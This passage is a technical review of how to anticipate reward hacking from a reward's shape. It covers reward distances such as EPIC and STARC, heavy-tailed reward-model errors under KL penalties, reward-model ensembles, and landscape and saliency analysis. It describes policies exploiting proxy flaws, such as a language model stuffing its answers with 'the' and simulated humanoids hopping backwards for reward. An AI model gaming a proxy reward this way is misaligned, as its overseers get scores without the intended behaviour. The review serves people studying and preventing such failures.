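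This result is useful for predicting hacking from a reward's shape because it separates out the roughness that shaping could have caused. But inferring that a rough reward was wrong relied on knowing that the true reward was simple. When the true reward is complicated, the remaining roughness could be legitimate.

### Measuring the distance to a known true reward

When the true reward is available, as it is in a benchmark, researchers can measure how far a proxy is from it. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because the corridor's two equivalent rewards differ by as much as 100. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that removes shaping and scale first. It treats the reward as a function R(s, a, s′) of the state, the action and the next state, and replaces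 it with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently at random. The corridor's bonuses show how this works. With all five cells equally likely, the average potential is 20. A jump from the middle cell to a random cell earns 0.9 × 20 − 100 = −82 on average, a jump from any other cell earns 18, and a jump from a random cell earns −2. The bonus of 90 for entering the middle cell therefore becomes 90 + 0.9 × (−82) − 18 − 0.9 × (−2) = 0, and the ridge is gone.

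The second step takes a sample of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and computes the correlation ρ between the two transformed rewards over it. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the regret, the true return lost by following the best policy for the proxy instead of the best policy for the true reward R:

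regret ≤ 16K·‖R‖₂·D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward's values. K is large enough that, at every step, neither best policy makes any transition with more than K times its probability under the coverage distribution. The bound goes to zero as D does, but can be very loose. For a 10 by 10 grid with four actions and uniform coverage, the general guarantee is only that K is at most 40,000.

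The experiments were more encouraging. In a simulated maze, a point had to get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards by four methods and designed a fifth, Mirage, to make the distance fail. They trained new policies on each reward. A policy trained on the true reward had a return of −5.2 under that reward.

| Reward | Distance, random coverage | Distance, expert coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | True return after training |
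|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to labelled rewards | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| From demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| From demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

For the four learned rewards, distance predicted return, even after Gleave and colleagues moved the wall. Four rewards in two clusters are a small sample, but distance also tracked regret closely at intermediate stages of reward learning. Two of the rewards were learned from demonstrations, by a method that learns a reward and a policy together. Those policies had true returns of −5.4 and −5.1, almost as good as the best, while policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards failed. The distance between rewards can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't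 take into account which policy will train on them.

Mirage matters most for reward hacking because it has an isolated peak that a policy might learn to exploit. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one state on the far side of the wall, where its reward is higher than at the goal. Random movement seldom reaches that state, and an expert almost never does. On either random or expert data, Mirage measured closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards did, although two of those were nearly perfect in practice. Only the mixture of random and expert behaviour visited the state often enough to reveal the difference.

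### Taking the environment into account

One weakness of EPIC's first step is that it uses the reward for jumps between arbitrary pairs of states. A home robot can't teleport across a room, so a learned reward hasn't been trained on such a jump and its score there is arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with a reward that matches a shaped version of the true one on every possible move and returns random noise on impossible moves. EPIC put this reward at a distance of 0.64 in one environment and 0.53 in another. But policies trained on it did as well as those trained on the true reward, so noise on impossible moves is another kind of roughness that does no harm.

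Wulfe and colleagues' alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to draw the next states, so it evaluates rewards on moves that are possible or nearly so. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm, DARD also corrected a wrong ranking by EPIC. With random coverage, EPIC placed a reward learned from preferences closer to the true reward than one fitted to labels (0.165 against 0.182), although the policy trained on the first had a return of 32.8 and the policy trained on the second 82.3. DARD reversed the order, with distances of 0.064 and 0.050, but that gap is small given the large difference in return. They also found that DARD works poorly for smooth rewards. If every move available from a state earns nearly the same reward, small errors in the learned reward dominate the comparison.

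*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) starts from the result that two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment if and only if they differ by shaping, by positive rescaling, or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. For example, if an action leads left or right with equal chance, a reward of 1 for either outcome is equivalent to a reward of −999 for left and 1,001 for right. A jump of 2,000 in reward between neighbouring outcomes can therefore also be harmless.

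A STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distance removes all three differences. One version replaces the reward with

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

in which S′ is the next state the environment actually produces and V(s) is the return from state s under some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. The averaging removes differences between outcomes. Shaping lowers V(s) by exactly Φ(s), so the potentials cancel. The method then divides each reward by its overall size and measures how far apart the two results are. Up to constant factors, this is the angle between rewards that appears in the early-stopping rule for the polytope of visit frequencies.

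The guarantee is tighter than EPIC's because it bounds the worst-case loss from below as well as above. If the proxy ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, switching from π₁ to π₂ lowers the true return by at most a fixed multiple of the distance, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible true returns. For some such pair, the loss is also at least another fixed multiple of the distance. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. The earlier result showed that almost every proxy is hackable, and the distance indicates how much true return the worst misranking could lose.

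Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC's bound is relative to the size of the reward's values, which may have little to do with what a policy can gain or lose. In the corridor, for example, the shaped reward contains a 90 and a −100, but the best and worst policies differ by only 0.729 in return, so a bound stated as a fraction of those large numbers could allow a loss of the full 0.729. Skalse and colleagues also prove that EPIC gives a positive distance to some pairs of rewards that rank all policies identically in every environment.

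EPIC ignores the environment by design. Two rewards can have the same best policy when a robot steers perfectly but different ones when the floor is slippery, and Gleave and colleagues wanted a distance that would detect this before deployment. Skalse and colleagues reply that you can compute STARC with the dynamics of whatever environment you care about, which works if you know where the policy will be deployed.

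Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, the correlation between distance and regret (of the best policies only) was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. STARC's correlation rose to 0.873 with a different formula for measuring size. In Reacher, where the distance had to be estimated by sampling, STARC ordered five rewards sensibly but gave about 0.9 for a shaped copy of the true reward, whose real distance is 0. It gave about 1.7 for an opposite reward, so the estimates are usable for ranking proxies but not for certifying that one is close to the true reward.

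Sampling is a weakness of EPIC too. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, generated 1,000 differently shaped versions of the same eight-state reward, which EPIC's first step should map to the same values. It did when the sample included every transition. When about a third were missing, some of the shaping remained, and the value for one transition varied across versions with a standard deviation of 2.84. With 77% missing, the standard deviation was 7.36. They propose a distance that copes better with missing transitions, and argue that STARC's need to estimate V partly defeats the purpose, because this can take about as much computation as training a policy.

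### The need for a reference

All these distances compare a proxy with another reward. Jenner and Gleave point out that EPIC therefore can't establish whether a learned reward is correct when there is no true reward to compare it with. Gleave and colleagues suggest two partial workarounds. A developer who can query the true reward a limited number of times can use the answers to build a stand-in, then compare many proxies with it. If there is no true reward to query, the developer can train several reward models by different methods and put more trust in those that agree. Agreement is weak evidence if the models learned from the same flawed data, because they may share a loophole.

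Recent work mostly uses the distances to check a reward against a known correct one. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends them for offline evaluation when ground-truth rewards are available. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses EPIC to score predicted rewards for goals described in language. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) instead compares how a learned reward and the true one rank a set of trajectories, because training policies in its environments would take too many resources.

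In *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026) worked with rewards from a vision-language model, which scores an image by how well it matches a description of the goal. In mountain car, they penalised the model whenever its reward changed out of proportion to the change in the car's state. This smoothing used no true rewards, yet it reduced the EPIC distance to the true reward from 0.31 to 0.23 and policies learned faster, so some of the jaggedness in the original reward was error. But they chose the penalty because they already knew that nearby states in this task should have similar rewards, and they didn't apply it to their two robot tasks, where that assumption was doubtful.

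Distance may predict performance less well for other kinds of proxy. EPIC's bound guarantees low regret only when the distance is small, and Gleave and colleagues' two successful rewards were learned from data generated by the true reward and ended up very close to it. A reward written from scratch might lead an agent to learn the same skill while scoring individual moves quite differently.

The reference reward can also be hackable. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward as code, a policy trains on it, and the language model revises the code. In HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward for walking or crawling, and two raters judged all 9 unnatural. Scripted policies that hopped while facing backwards or rocked in place earned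 about as much. A proxy at distance zero from that reference would reward the same behaviour.

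## Extreme scores on rarely seen inputs

Mirage looked almost identical to the true reward because its one flaw was near a state that rarely appears in ordinary data. A reward model for text may have many such flaws, since annotators compare only a tiny fraction of the possible answers. The KL penalty should help, because it discourages a policy from making rare answers common. But a high enough score can outweigh the penalty, so the outcome depends on the tail of the score distribution, meaning how quickly scores grow as answers get rarer.

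### How a heavy tail defeats the KL penalty

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. They prove that if the proxy scores of the starting policy's answers have a heavy tail, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has a mean proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the starting policy below ε. They call this result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

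Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t². A new policy raises that probability to 10/t by making all the answers above t more likely by the same factor. Errors above t average 2t, so this adds about (10/t) × 2t = 20 to the mean. The cost, in nats (the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural), is about

(10/t)·(log(10t) − 1)

which shrinks towards zero as t grows, while the gain stays at 20. If the error instead has an exponential tail, exceeding t with probability e^(−t), the policy has to raise that probability to about 20/t for the same gain, and the cost doesn't shrink.

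| Tail of the error | t | Starting probability | New probability | Gain in mean | KL cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t² | 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 20 | 0.08 |
| 1/t² | 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 0.00015 |
| e^(−t) | 1,000 | e^(−1,000) | 1 in 50 | 20 | 19.9 |
| e^(−t) | 1,000,000 | e^(−1,000,000) | 1 in 50,000 | 20 | 20.0 |

Under the exponential tail, a policy that gains 20 must have a KL divergence of at least about 17 nats. Under the heavy tail, a policy could gain 2,000 by raising the probability of scoring above t to 1,000/t, and the KL divergence would still approach zero as t grows.

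Kwa and colleagues also prove that as a policy's divergence approaches zero, so does the change it can make to the mean of a light-tailed quantity. If the true reward has a light tail and the error has a heavy one, the proxy return can therefore grow without limit while the true return barely changes.

### When weakening the penalty helps

The outlook is much better if the error and the true reward are independent and both have light tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true return of the best policy then grows without limit as the penalty coefficient β goes to zero, provided the true reward has no upper limit. For example, suppose the true reward V and the error X are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 2 and 1. The best policy raises the mean of V by 4/β and the mean of X by 1/β. With β at 1, the true return rises by 4 and the KL divergence from the original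 policy is 2.5 nats. Halving β raises the gain to 8 and the divergence to 10 nats. In both cases, error accounts for a fifth of the apparent improvement.

The same division appears without a KL penalty when a system keeps only answers whose proxy score exceeds a high threshold. When the error has the heavier tail, an extreme proxy score nearly always comes from an extreme error, and the true reward of the selected answers is about average. Kwa and colleagues simulated this by drawing up to 65,536 pairs of true reward V and error X and keeping the pair with the highest sum. The true reward rose throughout with normal errors, but with moderately heavy-tailed errors it peaked at around 100 to 1,000 draws in five of six cases and then declined.

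As with hackable pairs, a harmful policy can exist without training ever reaching it. For the 1/t² tail, the policy in the table with the smaller divergence is also the harder one to find. A few million sampled answers would include a one-in-a-million answer a few times, but almost certainly never a one-in-a-trillion answer. Kwa and colleagues think that, under a fixed β, the reward and the divergence will more likely both grow large, which allows real improvement. They are more worried about training that adjusts β to hold the divergence at a target, because the policy can then keep raising its score by making its rare hacks more extreme.

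Adding a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the" to a reward model's score produced the failure in an actual training run. The policy, a 1-billion-parameter language model, at first wrote reasonable text that used "the" slightly more than usual. Later it filled its answers with the word, and the proxy reward passed a billion, even though the training software adjusted the penalty to keep the divergence near a target. Limiting each reward to a fixed range would have prevented this.

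Limiting scores prevents unbounded gains but not reward hacking, because a policy can still be rewarded for a worthless answer that a judge scores 1. A limit can also create a new error. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading agent would no longer have a reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Measuring the tail before training

A developer can investigate whether a real reward model has heavy tails before training a policy. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens and 16,000 shorter texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B.

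They examined the scores mainly with Q-Q plots and the Hill estimator. A Q-Q plot compares the sorted scores with the values expected from a reference distribution, so a sample from that distribution lies on a straight line. If the reference is exponential, a heavy tail makes the plot curve upwards more and more steeply. The Hill estimator divides each of the k highest scores by the (k+1)th highest and averages the logarithms of these ratios. If the tail follows a power law such as 1/t², the estimate should stay roughly constant as k varies.

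For the texts written by Llama, the scores looked roughly normal, the exponential plot bent downwards and the Hill estimate never settled, which all suggest a light tail. The results for the random sequences were less clear. Their scores had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, with one outlier on the exponential plot, and the Hill estimate stayed near 0.20 over part of its range but fluctuated elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama result because a chat model is a more realistic starting policy than random tokens. A second, smaller reward model gave roughly normal scores even on random tokens.

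Sampling is a poor way to find very rare answers. If the starting policy writes some loophole once in a million answers, 16,000 samples have a 1.6% chance of including it. Kwa and colleagues therefore also ran a search that repeatedly swapped tokens to raise Starling's score. The best sequence scored 2.2377, compared with an average of 0.3329 for Llama's own texts, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340.

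A policy that wrote this sequence 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 0.01 × (1,339.7 − 4.6) = 13.35 nats, but its average score would rise by only 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.019. (The paper prints 0.02571, which doesn't follow from its own numbers, but the conclusion is the same.) A policy with the same divergence could raise the score far more by giving only the best-scoring 1.6 in a million of Llama's ordinary answers. So this search didn't find an extreme score that a policy could exploit with little divergence, though a stronger search might.

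### What a light tail leaves open

A light-tailed proxy reward is encouraging, but the theorem about real gains requires the error to be light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Nobody can measure the error without knowing the true reward. Both could have heavy tails that cancel when added together. For example, a reward model that never scores above 10 will make enormous errors on answers whose true value is in the thousands. Kwa and colleagues consider such cancellation unusual.

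Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Suppose the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. This error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of true reward. Yet a proxy score above 6 comes from a mediocre answer, with a true reward between −1 and 1, over a million times as often as from an excellent answer, with a true reward above 6. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the selected answers approaches 1. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but selection favours the top of the mediocre range. If the error were independent of the true reward, the average would keep rising without limit.

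They suspect that a reward model's error is related to the text's true quality, so text that triggers a large error may also be bad text. This would explain why other researchers see true reward fall during optimisation even though open reward models seem to have light tails. A histogram of proxy scores can't show whether error and quality are related.

Transforming a reward can also change its tails. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) raised the size of each score to a power while keeping its sign. With a power of 8, a score of 1 stays at 1, a 2 becomes 256 and a 3 becomes 6,561. This preserves the ranking of individual answers but can change the ranking of policies, because a policy's return is an average that a few extreme scores can now dominate.

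They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the original scores and on scores raised to the powers 6, 8 and 10, which made the tails heavier. A stronger reward model stood in for the true reward. With heavier tails and a KL penalty, the score from the stronger model rose and then collapsed. This is unusually direct evidence that the shape of a reward can affect hacking, since the proxy ranked the answers in the same order in every run. But the heavy tails were artificial, and Zhang and colleagues say that common open reward models look approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts, as Kwa and colleagues had found.

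The collapse didn't occur when they replaced the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. At order 2, the divergence of P from Q is

D₂(P‖Q) = log Σ P(x)²/Q(x)

In the earlier example with the 1/t² tail, the answers above t contribute (10/t)²/(1/t²) = 100 to the sum whatever t is, so the penalty for a gain of 20 stays at about 4.6 nats as t grows. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits the gain in proxy reward for a broad class of heavy tails, but that class excludes power laws such as 1/t².

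The tail measured before training may also change during training, because training changes which answers the policy writes. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to attack a reward model with nonsensical token sequences. With a KL penalty, the scores had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. With a Rényi penalty, the tail was closer to that of a normal distribution.

### Tails that differ between prompts

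The tail may also differ from one prompt to the next. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimate it separately for each prompt from the scores of sampled answers. They rescale scores to lie between 0 and 1, so a heavy tail in the usual sense is impossible. They use the term for a prompt with many answers near the maximum, and model the chance that a score r is within u of it as

P(1 − r ≤ u) ≈ u^(1/κ)

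One answer in 10,000 scores above 0.99 when κ is 0.5, compared with one in ten when κ is 2. Estimates of κ from 1,024 answers to each of 500 prompts varied widely between these two kinds of tail.

The method uses the estimate to decide how strongly to favour the highest-scoring answer. It favours high scores strongly when they are rare, since they may belong to good answers, and is more cautious when they are common, since choosing among them may mostly select for error. On mathematics and multiple-choice problems with known answers, the method avoided the late decline in accuracy that came from always taking the highest score, and it was more accurate than a rule that was equally cautious in every case.

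This is a practical way to use score geometry without access to the true reward, but it is for selecting among finished answers, not for training. The estimate is also noisy with fewer than 50 samples, and Hsu and colleagues warn that a distribution with several peaks can distort it. A loophole could well produce such a distribution, with ordinary answers in one cluster of scores and successful hacks in another.

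### Disagreement as a map of poor coverage

A histogram can show that some scores are extreme, but not whether preference data support them. One way to check is to train several reward models on the same data with different random seeds. The models should give similar scores where the data are plentiful, but their scores may differ elsewhere because each model has to extrapolate. High disagreement therefore marks inputs that the data cover poorly.

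In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this by training 25 reward models for each task and model size. They pretrained five language models with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out preference data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 summaries, they gave their highest scores to different summaries more than half the time. Disagreement grew during reinforcement learning, especially under a weak KL penalty.

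Preference training leaves an arbitrary constant in each model's scores for a prompt, so models that rank answers identically could appear to disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss that keeps the scores centred near zero.

A developer can also lower the reward when several reward models disagree. Suppose five models score an answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6. The mean is 2, which still rewards the policy for exploiting the fifth model. The minimum is 1. The variance is 4, so subtracting half of it from the mean gives 0. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested all three rules with five small reward models, using a much larger reward model as the true reward. When they selected the best of up to 12,500 answers, the minimum and the variance penalty prevented any late decline in true reward, even after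 they deliberately mislabelled 25% of the preference data. With the mislabelled data, the mean did not prevent the decline.

In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules alone reduced the decline, and adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate it and ended with a noticeably lower true reward.

Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human preference data in two of their three tasks, had less success with ensembles. Summaries selected by one of their largest reward models beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. An ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and one whose members had different pretraining raised it to 90%. The gain from different pretraining suggests that reward models inherit some errors from the language model they start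 from, and that reshuffling the preference data can't expose these errors. Some reward hacking remained with every kind of ensemble.

More recently, *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways of estimating uncertainty, including ensembles and a Bayesian method based on how well the training data cover an answer's features. None was best in every setting, and the choice of starting model had a large effect. Larger reward models brought diminishing returns, apparently because they were more often confidently wrong. *RewardUQ* includes no reinforcement learning experiments, so its rankings don't establish which method would best warn of hacking. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) also reports that existing methods are inconsistent across datasets, though they usually help identify reliable scores.

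Developers can also lower unsupported scores directly. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes fine-tuning a reward model to avoid overestimating answers unlike its training data. A policy trained on the original model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, while a policy trained on the pessimistic model did better without the penalty. This is some evidence that the first policy did worse without the penalty because of the overestimates, not because of its distance from the starting policy.

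### Errors that every model shares

If all five models score a bad answer 6, the variance is zero, and none of the three rules lowers the reward. Eisenstein and colleagues found several such cases. After training for helpfulness, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the policy was trained for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. Policies trained on individual members of the ensemble changed in the same ways. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the models had extrapolated the same mistaken pattern to answers far from their data, where ensembles are known to underestimate uncertainty.

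Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much averaging can help. Suppose J models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between pairs. Then

variance of the mean error = σ²·(1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J)

expected disagreement = σ²·(1 − ρ)·(J − 1)/J

where disagreement is the variance of the models' scores for one answer, once any constant offsets between models have been removed. As the correlation rises, disagreement falls but the error that survives averaging grows. With a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce the error variance only as much as 1.7 independent ones would, and 100 models are equivalent to fewer than two.

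The error left after averaging matters more when a system chooses from more answers. If errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, Afrin and Shihab prove that the score of the best-scoring of K answers overstates its quality by at most √(2v·log K) on average, again leaving out constant offsets. Here v is essentially the variance of the mean error. If σ² is 1, the correlation between the models' errors is 0.5 and K is 1,000, this limit is 2.9 points for five models and 2.6 for a hundred. For five models with uncorrelated errors, it would be 1.7.

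No analysis of the scores alone can detect the shared part of the error. Suppose every model gives lists an extra point. Either lists really are a point better, or all the models overrate them by a point. The scores and the disagreement between models would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside information or further assumptions. Afrin and Shihab prove this for any shared error that varies between answers and for any number of models.

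The obvious outside source is a stronger judge, but its mistakes can look like errors shared by the ensemble. If the judge underrates an answer, every model in the ensemble appears to overrate it. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures can correct for this if their errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. The developer computes the ensemble's apparent errors against each measure separately, then takes the covariance between the two sets, in which the measures' errors cancel on average. Afrin and Shihab recommend measures that work in different ways, such as an exact answer checker and a separate judge, because two similar language models would probably make some of the same mistakes.

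## Plots, saliency maps and complete score lists

Histograms and measures of disagreement compress thousands of scores into a few numbers. A developer can also look at the reward more directly to look for flaws that nobody thought to measure. Researchers have tried this with plots, maps of which parts of an input affect its score, and complete lists of scores for very short answers.

### Plotting a return surface

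A policy network can have millions of parameters, so a plot can show only a thin slice of its return surface. The researcher starts from a trained policy with parameters θ, picks two random directions d₁ and d₂ in parameter space, and estimates the return of the policy with parameters

θ + x·d₁ + y·d₂

at each point (x, y) of a grid. That return is the height of the plot at that point.

The lengths of d₁ and d₂ should depend on the size of the network's weights. In a typical network, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next leaves the behaviour unchanged, so a move of the same length can have a large effect on one network and a tiny effect on another that behaves identically. Sullivan and colleagues use a correction from *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017), which rescales each part of a random direction to the size of the corresponding part of the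 network. Most of their plots have 31 by 31 points, and they ran each of the 961 policies for at least 200,000 environment steps, so a single plot took more than 190 million steps.

Sullivan and colleagues took their 27 environments from Gym, a widely used collection of test tasks. Easy tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, produced plots with broad hills and plateaus, while games with rare rewards mostly produced flat or spiky ones. When they trained 18 new policies in each of four environments, the plots for each environment looked very similar. Some of the spikes may still be noise, since the standard error of the estimated returns in the game Montezuma's Revenge was 65% of their mean.

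### Cliffs in the direction of training

Random directions are seldom close to the direction of training. The expected absolute cosine of the angle between two random directions in n dimensions is about √(2/(πn)), which is 0.0008 for a million parameters, so they are nearly at right angles. Sullivan and colleagues therefore also plotted the return along the policy gradient, the direction in which it initially rises fastest. They classed a stage of training as a cliff if the return fell by at least half within a short distance in that direction and the fall was at least a quarter of the range of returns on the plot. They found cliffs at least occasionally in almost every environment.

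To test whether the cliffs affect training, the researchers briefly trained 12 policies facing a cliff and 12 that were not, using two algorithms on each. A2C (advantage actor-critic) follows an estimate of the gradient. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) does too, but limits how much one update can change the policy. Across eight combinations of settings, A2C always lost return at the cliffs, by between 0.3% and 8.5%, and gained elsewhere in seven of the eight. PPO's average change never exceeded 0.4% in either group. This supports the common belief that PPO avoids cliffs, but PPO hardly improved the ordinary policies either, so it may have avoided the cliffs partly by barely changing the policies. Some settings used deliberately oversized steps to make sure A2C reached the edge.

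These cliffs indicate how easily a policy can learn under the given reward, and they would be just as steep if that reward were wrong. Falling off one also differs from reward hacking because it lowers the proxy reward instead of raising it.

A plot can sometimes reveal an unwanted solution. In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019) balance a simulated pendulum with a single-parameter controller, so they can plot every possible policy. The penalty at each step is α² + wτ², where α is the angle from upright, τ is the torque, and w is the weight on effort. The curve has one valley where the controller holds the pendulum up and another where it applies almost no torque and lets the pendulum hang. Raising w makes the two valleys more nearly equal, so an optimiser is more likely to settle in the wrong one. A designer could learn this before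 training, but would have to check what the pendulum does in each valley and already know that it should be upright.

Ridges on a return surface may also come from how a designer represents behaviour. When Hämäläinen and colleagues plotted a simulated humanoid's movement task over sequences of individual actions, the surface was noisy, with long ridges and valleys. It was much smoother when they plotted the task over the parameters of a neural-network policy.

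### What a slice leaves out

A slice can easily miss an isolated peak. Hämäläinen and colleagues illustrate this with a function of d variables that has a peak of height 1 at the point (1, 1, …, 1) and another of height 0.8 at (−1, −1, …, −1):

f(x) = exp(−½‖x − 1‖²) + 0.8·exp(−½‖x + 1‖²)

The plot shows both peaks when there are only two variables, but with d variables, a random plane through the higher peak misses the lower one by an average squared distance of 4d − 8. For ten variables this is 32, far enough that the lower peak adds less than one ten-millionth to the height of the plot. A policy network has far more than ten parameters, so a plot centred on a trained policy would almost certainly miss a narrow peak elsewhere, even one nearly as high.

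Slices can also misrepresent the point at their centre. Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, prove that the expected curvature in a random projection is proportional to the average curvature over all directions. Suppose a return surface has 1,000 dimensions and curves downwards in 999 of them, with curvature −1, and upwards in the last, with curvature 500. The average is about −0.5, so a typical plot shows a peak even though the surface rises steeply in one direction.

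Hämäläinen and colleagues conclude that random slices miss many problems (low sensitivity), but the problems they do show are usually real (high specificity). One exception matters when looking for isolated peaks, because a single curved ridge can cross the slice twice and look like two separate peaks.

Plots of the reward landscape have to discard information too. *SLOPE* (2026), a paper on learning from sparse rewards, plots predicted reward over states compressed to two dimensions. It leaves out the successful states because their very high predicted rewards would have distorted the surface. This was safe because the researchers knew the true rewards. Someone who didn't know them might remove the only evidence of a flaw by dropping extreme scores to make a plot readable.

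### Saliency maps and invented inputs

A researcher can also take one input and check which parts of it the score depends on. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, did this with reward models that score images. A gradient saliency map shows how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the reward. An occlusion map shows how much the reward changes when one region at a time is blurred. Michaud and colleagues used these maps to guess what a reward model was doing, then tested the guess on inputs they made by hand.

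In one experiment, an agent moved through a small grid towards a goal block, and the true reward was 1 when it covered the block. The researchers trained a reward model on correctly labelled moves by an expert. The saliency map showed that the model's score depended almost entirely on the picture after the move, although the true reward also depends on the picture before the move, which shows where the goal was. The researchers guessed that the model gave 1 whenever no goal was visible, because in the expert's moves this happened only when the agent was standing on the goal.

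The invented inputs confirmed the guess. With the goal deleted from the picture, the reward was close to 1. With two goals and the agent standing on one of them, it was close to 0, and with many goals it was negative. Michaud and colleagues found this loophole without training a policy. They point out that if the environment contained an object that removed all the goals, an agent trained on this reward would learn to go to it.

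But the loophole did not predict how policies would behave in the environments tested. In a version of the grid that always had two goals, policies trained on the flawed reward did about as well as policies trained on the true reward. The flawed reward still gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less for everything else, so reaching a goal was still the best option.

Two Atari games gave a similar result. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks, the occlusion map highlighted the ball. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it highlighted the score display, because the score changes at the moment the reward arrives. The Seaquest reward model had learned to rely on the display, and its output became much noisier when Michaud and colleagues removed it.

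| Game | Score display | True return, trained on true reward | True return, trained on learned reward | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

Even without the display, the Seaquest reward kept at least as large a share of the achievable return as the Breakout reward, although the Seaquest map looked alarming and the Breakout map looked sensible. The two games aren't strictly comparable, but ranking these rewards by their maps would not have helped a developer.

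Michaud and colleagues explain that saliency methods treat every change in output as equally important. Rescaling the scores would change the map but not the best policy, while swapping the scores of the best and second-best states might barely change the map. Gradient maps are also local, so they miss a wrong score in the middle of a plateau, where the gradient is zero. Michaud and colleagues also warn that saliency methods could create a false sense of security, because they can reveal problems but aren't guaranteed to.

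### Contrasting two courses of action

Inventing inputs by hand is slow, and some invented inputs could never occur. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) automates the process. Its method takes part of an agent's actual path, generates an alternative from the same starting state, and shows the average reward of each. For example, if a car scores 4 when it drives straight and 2 when it swerves, a viewer may infer that the reward penalises swerving.

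A search algorithm looks for the most useful alternatives according to six criteria, including a large difference in reward within each pair and a close resemblance to the original. To test the results, Wehner and colleagues used a neural network in place of human viewers. They trained it on 800 pairs from a simulated fire rescue, then had it predict the rewards of new paths from 46 hand-written features. The correlation between its predictions and the actual rewards was at most 0.60, so the predictions accounted for at most a little over a third of the variation. The test covered only one learned reward in one grid environment.

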